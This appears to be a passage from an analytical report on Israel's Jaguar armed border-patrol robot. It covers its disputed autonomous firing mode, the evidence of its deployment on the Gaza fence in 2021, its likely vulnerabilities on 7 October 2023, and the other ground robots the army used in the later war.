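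If IAI thought autonomous fire too immature to sell on its newest robot, it would be a little strange for the smaller Jaguar to have been using it at the fence since the spring. But this evidence is indirect, and Avni also said that the decision belonged to the user, which for the Jaguar is the army that helped develop it. IAI does sell other weapons with a choice of modes. Gerald Mako notes in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design V* (2026) that the company's Harpy family of loitering munitions, drones that circle and then dive into a target, includes a more autonomous mode for attacking radars and one with a human in the loop.

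The army's most recent statement is broader. In June 2026 Major A., who runs a centre that develops robots for urgent needs at the front, told The Jerusalem Post, "We always have a human operator in the loop, especially when pulling the trigger." The interview, *IDF Accelerating Deployment of Robots across Frontlines* (Ahronheim, 2026), covers robotic bulldozers, converted troop carriers and several smaller machines but does not mention the Jaguar. The statement describes general policy, so it should also apply to the Jaguar, and it contradicts the idea that the army lets ground robots shoot people on their own. It would still allow software to time the shot after a human has pulled the trigger.

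Such a policy is also easier to change than a law. In a 2024 submission to the UN, Israel argued that international law does not require "human control" over weapons, and that such control is "not an end in and of itself". Mako finds that Israeli manufacturers promise a human in the loop without specifying how much that person must do. The safeguards in the missiles and drones Mako examined depend on the operator's attention and a working data link, and little in their design would prevent an unlawful attack if either failed. A remotely operated gun has the same weakness. The army and its suppliers are also working on groups of robots that operate together. Golan Malca of TSG, an Israeli defence company, told The Jerusalem Post that its software detects threats and ranks them for the robot to handle. An operator supervising several machines, each with its own ranked list, could approve every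 shot yet have very little time to think about any of them.

### Which account the evidence favours

The evidence favours the army's account of ordinary patrols, in which a person at a screen selects the target and pulls the trigger, and software helps with aiming. The soldier in the video, Shephard's description of the command post and the design of the Pitbull's controls all support this. These sources mostly trace back to the army and its suppliers, who have an interest in saying that a human decides. But the other account rests on one sentence with no named source, and someone approaching the fence on foot usually leaves enough time for a human to decide.

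Egozi's report could still be true of a mode that the army has installed but rarely or never uses, and nothing the army has published about the Jaguar rules that out. The Pitbull's technical manual and the settings on the army's vehicles would show whether such a mode exists and what can trigger it. Mako writes that Israel conducts legal reviews of new weapons as a matter of domestic practice, so there may also be a review of the Jaguar that lists its firing modes. To find out what happened in a particular shooting, an investigator would need the vehicle's log of when someone selected the target, when someone pulled the trigger and when the gun fired. A logged shot with no trigger pull before it would confirm Egozi's report.

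## Whether it was deployed and did the job

The army almost certainly had at least one Jaguar on the Gaza border in 2021. It is much harder to establish whether Jaguars ever routinely patrolled there in place of soldiers. Nearly every report of the robot in use falls between April 2021 and June 2022, and most are only a sentence long.

### From announcement to use, April to September 2021

The introduction to the IDF page of 27 April 2021 says the army was still integrating the robot into the Gaza Division, which guards the border, but the next paragraph says the system already watches it around the clock. Both could be true of a vehicle on trial, though the second statement reads like advertising copy for a finished product. The army's Hebrew headline, which theoderich reproduces, tells soldiers that the Jaguar "is going to guard the fence in Gaza with you". That suggests the work had yet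 to start, and that the robot would join the soldiers rather than replace them.

In June 2021, a month after an eleven-day war between Israel and Hamas, The Jerusalem Post still wrote that the Gaza Division "will soon deploy" the Jaguar. Early that summer, a photograph of the robot circulated that, according to The National Interest, was posted by the armed wing of a small Marxist-Leninist Palestinian group. Roblin thought it appeared to confirm that the army had deployed armed Jaguars at the fence. The photograph is valuable because it came from the army's enemies, while almost all the other evidence came from the army, its suppliers or reporters relying on them. But it is undated and doesn't show whether the robot was on patrol or still on trial.

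The army then confirmed to Shephard for the first time, probably in mid-June, that it was using the Jaguar along the border. The date is inferred from the caption on Shephard's picture, which matches the wording of a 19 June social-media post that The EurAsian Times reproduces. This on-the-record statement to a trade journalist is the firmest evidence of use. But the spokesperson also mentioned an "operational evaluation", and it is unclear whether that had finished, so by "using" the army may have meant "testing".

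Other outlets soon reported the deployment as fact. The Defense Post wrote that Israel "has deployed" the robot. In September 2021, Bernstein and Jeffery of the Associated Press covered the launch of another robot, the REX MKII, in *Israeli firm unveils armed robot to patrol volatile borders*, and wrote that the army was "already using" the Jaguar on patrols. The longer version of their story in Israel Hayom cites the army's website for the Jaguar's features but no source for the patrols, so it adds little to what the army had told Shephard. No public report gives the number of Jaguars, identifies the stretch of fence they covered, or mentions any intruder they found.

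### Officers say the project has stalled

Some months later The Jerusalem Post published an article headlined *IDF's 'smart and deadly' robot project held up by slew of issues*. It most likely dates from the winter of 2021–22, because it mentions the May 2021 war and the army's publicity of "last summer" but not the next round of fighting in August 2022.

Officers in Southern Command, which is responsible for the Gaza border, told the newspaper that the smart and deadly border was not progressing as expected. They described technical difficulties that nobody seemed to be overcoming and arguments within the army about how to proceed. An officer from the ground forces cited "significant gaps in the integration between the systems", high safety requirements and difficulty getting approval to fire from a distance. The officer said the army had been very apprehensive about using the machines during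 the May 2021 war because it feared errors by the quadcopters or the remotely controlled vehicles.

In a closed conversation, the same officer accused whoever had rushed to publicise the project of giving the false impression that it was nearly ready. The project was costing a lot of money, and Major General Tamir Yedai, the commander of the ground forces, would soon have to decide how to take it forward. The newspaper added that a related project, "advance guard", which was meant to send remotely controlled vehicles deep into enemy territory, was also behind schedule. For several years the army had not decided to declare it operational.

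The difficulty with approving fire is a little surprising, because soldiers had been firing remotely from pillboxes on the same border for years. The officer did not explain it, but one likely reason is that a pillbox always overlooks the same ground, so the army can work out in advance where bullets might land and keep its own people away. With a vehicle, someone has to repeat this check wherever it stops.

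The officer's account of the war is also hard to reconcile with the army's publicity. In June 2021 The Jerusalem Post reported that the army "relied heavily on robots and machine learning" in the fighting. But the senior officer it quoted spoke only of artificial intelligence, and the article does not say that a Jaguar took part.

The IDF Spokesperson's Unit replied that the project was in a "learning and operational development phase" with the defence industries, and that the army wanted to draw lessons before extending it to other areas. It said the project had completed a first operational trial in the northern sector of the Gaza Strip and then, "due to development challenges", had moved on to "the relevant bodies", which it did not name. The army said that progress continued, that its main consideration was whether the tools could do the job in that sector, and that it had already put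 some processes from the project into practice. It did not respond to the points about remote fire and the May war.

The critics were anonymous and may have been losing the internal argument. Their complaints also concern the whole project, and the article refers to "remotely controlled vehicles" without naming the Jaguar. But in June 2021 the army had described the Jaguar as one of the most innovative ground robots of the project in the northern part of the Gaza border, where the trial took place. The 2021 patrols were therefore probably part or all of the trial. That would explain how the army could say it was using the robot while its officers said the project was far from ready.

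The last claim that the Jaguar was in use came in June 2022 from General Robotics, which makes its gun mount. The company's publicity for an arms fair, which Valpolini published, briefly described the Jaguar as "operated by the Israel Defense Forces" on the border. This is some evidence that the army had not dropped the robot after the trial. But the company benefits if buyers think its product is in service, and an army can operate a vehicle it is still testing.

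### 7 October 2023

Hamas attacked the border at about 6:30 a.m. on 7 October 2023. *The October 7 Hamas attack* (Carchidi, 2023), an analysis for the Middle East Institute, describes how the attackers first targeted the army's equipment. Small drones dropped explosives on the generators of communications towers and on some of the remotely controlled gun posts. Snipers shot at cameras and at the guns' exposed ammunition boxes. Hamas also jammed communications from the army's Gaza headquarters to stop it from raising the alarm. It then fired about 3,000 rockets in 20 minutes, while its fighters broke through the fence with explosives and bulldozers.

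No known public account, in English or Hebrew, places a Jaguar at the fence that day. Five days later, Business Today (2023) repeated the army's 2021 claims about the robot and suggested that the technology could help in the coming offensive. The Jaguars may have been in storage, charging, destroyed early, or no longer on the border.

The Jaguar is harder to plan an attack on than the gun posts that failed, because it moves. The posts stood in known places, so Hamas could plan a drone attack on each of them in advance. The Jaguar can also stay back from the fence and drive to a breach. However, its patrol road and charging stations are fixed, which reduces this advantage. If two Jaguars shared a stretch of fence and took turns charging, an attacker who knew where the charging station was could expect to find one of them there much of the time.

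Once a drone found it, a Jaguar would probably fare no better than a gun post. Its gun, cameras and ammunition are on top, and a 1.5-ton vehicle cannot carry much armour. General Robotics says it can equip the Pitbull to fight drones, but nobody has reported that the army's Jaguars have that equipment. The mount tilts up only about 60 degrees, so it could fire at an approaching drone 100 metres up only until the drone was about 58 metres away horizontally. A drone that drops grenades has to get almost directly overhead, where the gun could not hit it. The gun would also soon run out of ammunition against dozens of attackers at a breach, because nobody would be there to reload it.

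The Jaguar's communications look more vulnerable than those of the older gun posts because it needs radio, whereas the posts use fibre-optic cables that an enemy cannot jam. If jamming or the loss of a tower cuts the radio link, the vehicle may be able to keep driving, but a soldier in the control room can no longer see through its cameras or fire its gun.

Both systems also depend on the people in the control room. Hamas fighters overran the observation base at Nahal Oz, and Carchidi cites reports that the attackers knew exactly where to find the communications servers inside the border bases. More robots at the fence would not have helped if nobody was left to operate them. An autonomous firing mode would remove that dependence, but it would have been extremely dangerous to the Israelis there that morning, because soldiers, residents and attackers were all moving around the border.

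### The claim about a battalion

Roblin reported in The National Interest that Jaguars would "supposedly" let the army guard the barrier with one fewer battalion. He gave no source, and no public evidence shows that the army withdrew a battalion because of the robots.

There were indeed few soldiers near the fence on 7 October, but *Gaza fence limitations*, a Times of Israel article reprinted in The Australian Jewish News, gives other reasons. The army had moved forces to the West Bank, and it trusted the high-tech barrier enough to think it did not need many troops nearby. Carchidi's list of the technology behind that confidence includes drones, sensors, cameras and remotely controlled machine guns, but not patrol robots.

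The claim also implies a large fleet. Keeping a jeep with a crew of four on patrol around the clock takes twelve soldiers working eight-hour shifts. Replacing 500 soldiers, a plausible size for a battalion, would therefore mean replacing about forty such patrols, or one for every 1.6 kilometres of the 65-kilometre barrier. The army would also need spare robots to cover for those that were charging. It might need fewer robots if the battalion's other duties also shrank, for example because fewer troops had to stand by to rescue a patrol.

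Even then, removing the battalion would have been risky. Saar Koursh, who ran the company that built and maintained the fence, said in 2018 that a crowd of thousands could cross it in about 30 seconds. The fence was meant to give warning so that troops behind it could respond, and a patrol robot mostly adds more warning.

### The robots the army used in the war

The war that followed made Israel one of the world's heaviest users of ground robots. The Haaretz article *Gaza becomes Israel’s testing ground for military robots* (Cohen, 2024) described the early experiments, and CTech surveyed the robots in use that August.

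| Machine | What it is | Reported uses | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | Armoured D9 bulldozer with a remote-control and self-driving kit from Elta | Clearing routes, demolishing buildings, uncovering buried explosives | CTech, Cohen |
| Converted M113 | Troop carrier from the 1960s, driven remotely | Carrying supplies; according to Palestinians, also as a bomb set off remotely | CTech |
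| MTGR | 13-kilogram robot made by Roboteam | Searching tunnels for explosives and hidden openings | Schweiger |
| Vision 60 | Four-legged robot weighing 51 kilograms | Checking buildings and tunnels before soldiers and dogs go in | Cohen |
| Rooster | Small drone in a cage that rolls along the ground | Looking for traps inside buildings | Cohen |

The Panda and the converted M113 spread quickly. Israel Hayom (2024) reports that the army greatly expanded its use of the Panda after anti-tank missiles hit several crewed bulldozers. CTech counted only a few converted M113s in August 2024. By June 2026 there were several hundred, with thousands more awaiting conversion, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Inside the IDF push to deploy smarter, faster robots across the frontlines*. The article adds that the Panda had been operational since 2022 and that soldiers could now control it from tens of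 kilometres away, compared with three to five kilometres previously.

None of these accounts mentions the Jaguar. *Robots being used to reduce risks to soldiers in combat* (Jerusalem Post, 4 November 2026) doesn't mention it either, though it reports the army's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, as saying that robots now often enter battle before soldiers. *מחסלים, הורסים ומטהרים* (Arutz Sheva, 2026), a short item from later that month on the army's robotics unit, says the unit's machines can kill militants as well as demolish buildings, in Gaza, Lebanon and the West Bank, but does not identify the models.

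The makers have also said little about the Jaguar, although a company would normally be glad to mention an armed robot with five years of border service. In October 2024, IAI advertised its robots' part in the war with a video that showed M113s and bulldozers, as Lappin reported for Janes in *IAI says Israeli military is using its teaming system*. *Meet Panda, IDF’s driverless D9 bulldozer built to take the first fire*, published by Ynetnews in September 2026, listed the ground vehicles that Elta was equipping with new communications and sensors. It named the Panda, autonomous trucks and the REX MK3, but not the Jaguar.

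### What the silence can show

Secrecy could explain some of this. CTech says much of the army's unmanned arsenal is classified, and the June 2026 Jerusalem Post article refers to other ground robots "already known to be in service" without listing them. The army publicised the Jaguar in 2021, so it had no reason to hide that the robot existed, but it could still want to hide how many it has and where they are.

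The reporters were also mostly writing about combat in tunnels and ruined streets, so they had little reason to mention a few Jaguars driving along the border road. The lack of coverage is therefore weak evidence about whether the robot still patrols the fence.

The lack of reports is much stronger evidence about the Jaguar's other planned role. The army had told Shephard that it wanted to use the Jaguar with troops on the move, and Roblin expected it to scout ahead of them. After October 2023 the army spent years in that kind of fighting, and it badly wanted machines that could go in before soldiers. Journalists described bulldozers, old troop carriers and robot dogs going in first. Somebody would probably have mentioned Jaguars if they had been there in any numbers.

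The Panda's success does not show that the army solved the problems its officers had described on the border, because a bulldozer without a gun needs no approval to fire. The army already owned the bulldozers and M113s, and it lost soldiers whenever a manned one was hit, so a conversion kit had an obvious use from the start. The Jaguar was a new vehicle, and its main selling point was a remotely fired gun, which the officer in the ground forces said was hard to get approved.

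Three sources allude to earlier failures, but none says which projects failed, so it is unclear whether the Jaguar was one of them. Yossi Wolf, the head of Roboteam, told Schweiger that there had been pilot programmes for unmanned systems before the war, but never on the scale seen in Gaza. Wolf sells competing robots, although his remark fits what the army said about its trial. Cohen mentions "unsuccessful projects" and says the 7 October attack strengthened doubts about relying on technology. In February 2026 The Jerusalem Post reported that the Defence Ministry's directorate for AI and autonomy had tightened its oversight after "high-budget projects that failed the reality test" and now reviews schedules, budgets and operational requirements every quarter.

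The directorate's head, Yaron Sarig, called the conflict "the first robotics war" and said Israel had deployed tens of thousands of autonomous systems (Israel Ministry of Defense, *This is the First Robotics War*, 2025). That total includes drones, so it is weak evidence of how widely patrol vehicles were used.

### IAI's new border system

Around January 2026 IAI presented another system for guarding Israel's borders. Calcalist's *Arrow developer IAI unveils new autonomous border defense system* describes sensors, reconnaissance drones with small radars that can see through fog, armed drones and autonomous ground vehicles, all controlled by a small team of operators in one command centre. IAI also plans to add a light aircraft it is developing with the American company L3Harris. The company had shown the system to army commanders and said it drew on the failures of 7 October.

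Much of this resembles the smart and deadly border of 2021, which also combined sensors, attack drones and unmanned vehicles. The main difference is which machines do the shooting. The article assigns precision strikes to the armed drones and mentions the ground vehicles only in passing, without naming a model or a weapon. IAI's chief executive, Boaz Levy, called the newer system "the first system of its kind to be successfully demonstrated in Israel". He was promoting it, but if he is right, the 2021 project was never successfully demonstrated there.

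Drones based well behind the border would be harder to destroy in the first minutes of an attack than guns on the fence, but they would still need radio links and a working control room. IAI says the system passed tests that simulated complex border attacks, but Calcalist does not report whether the testers tried jamming the links or knocking out the command centre, as Hamas did.
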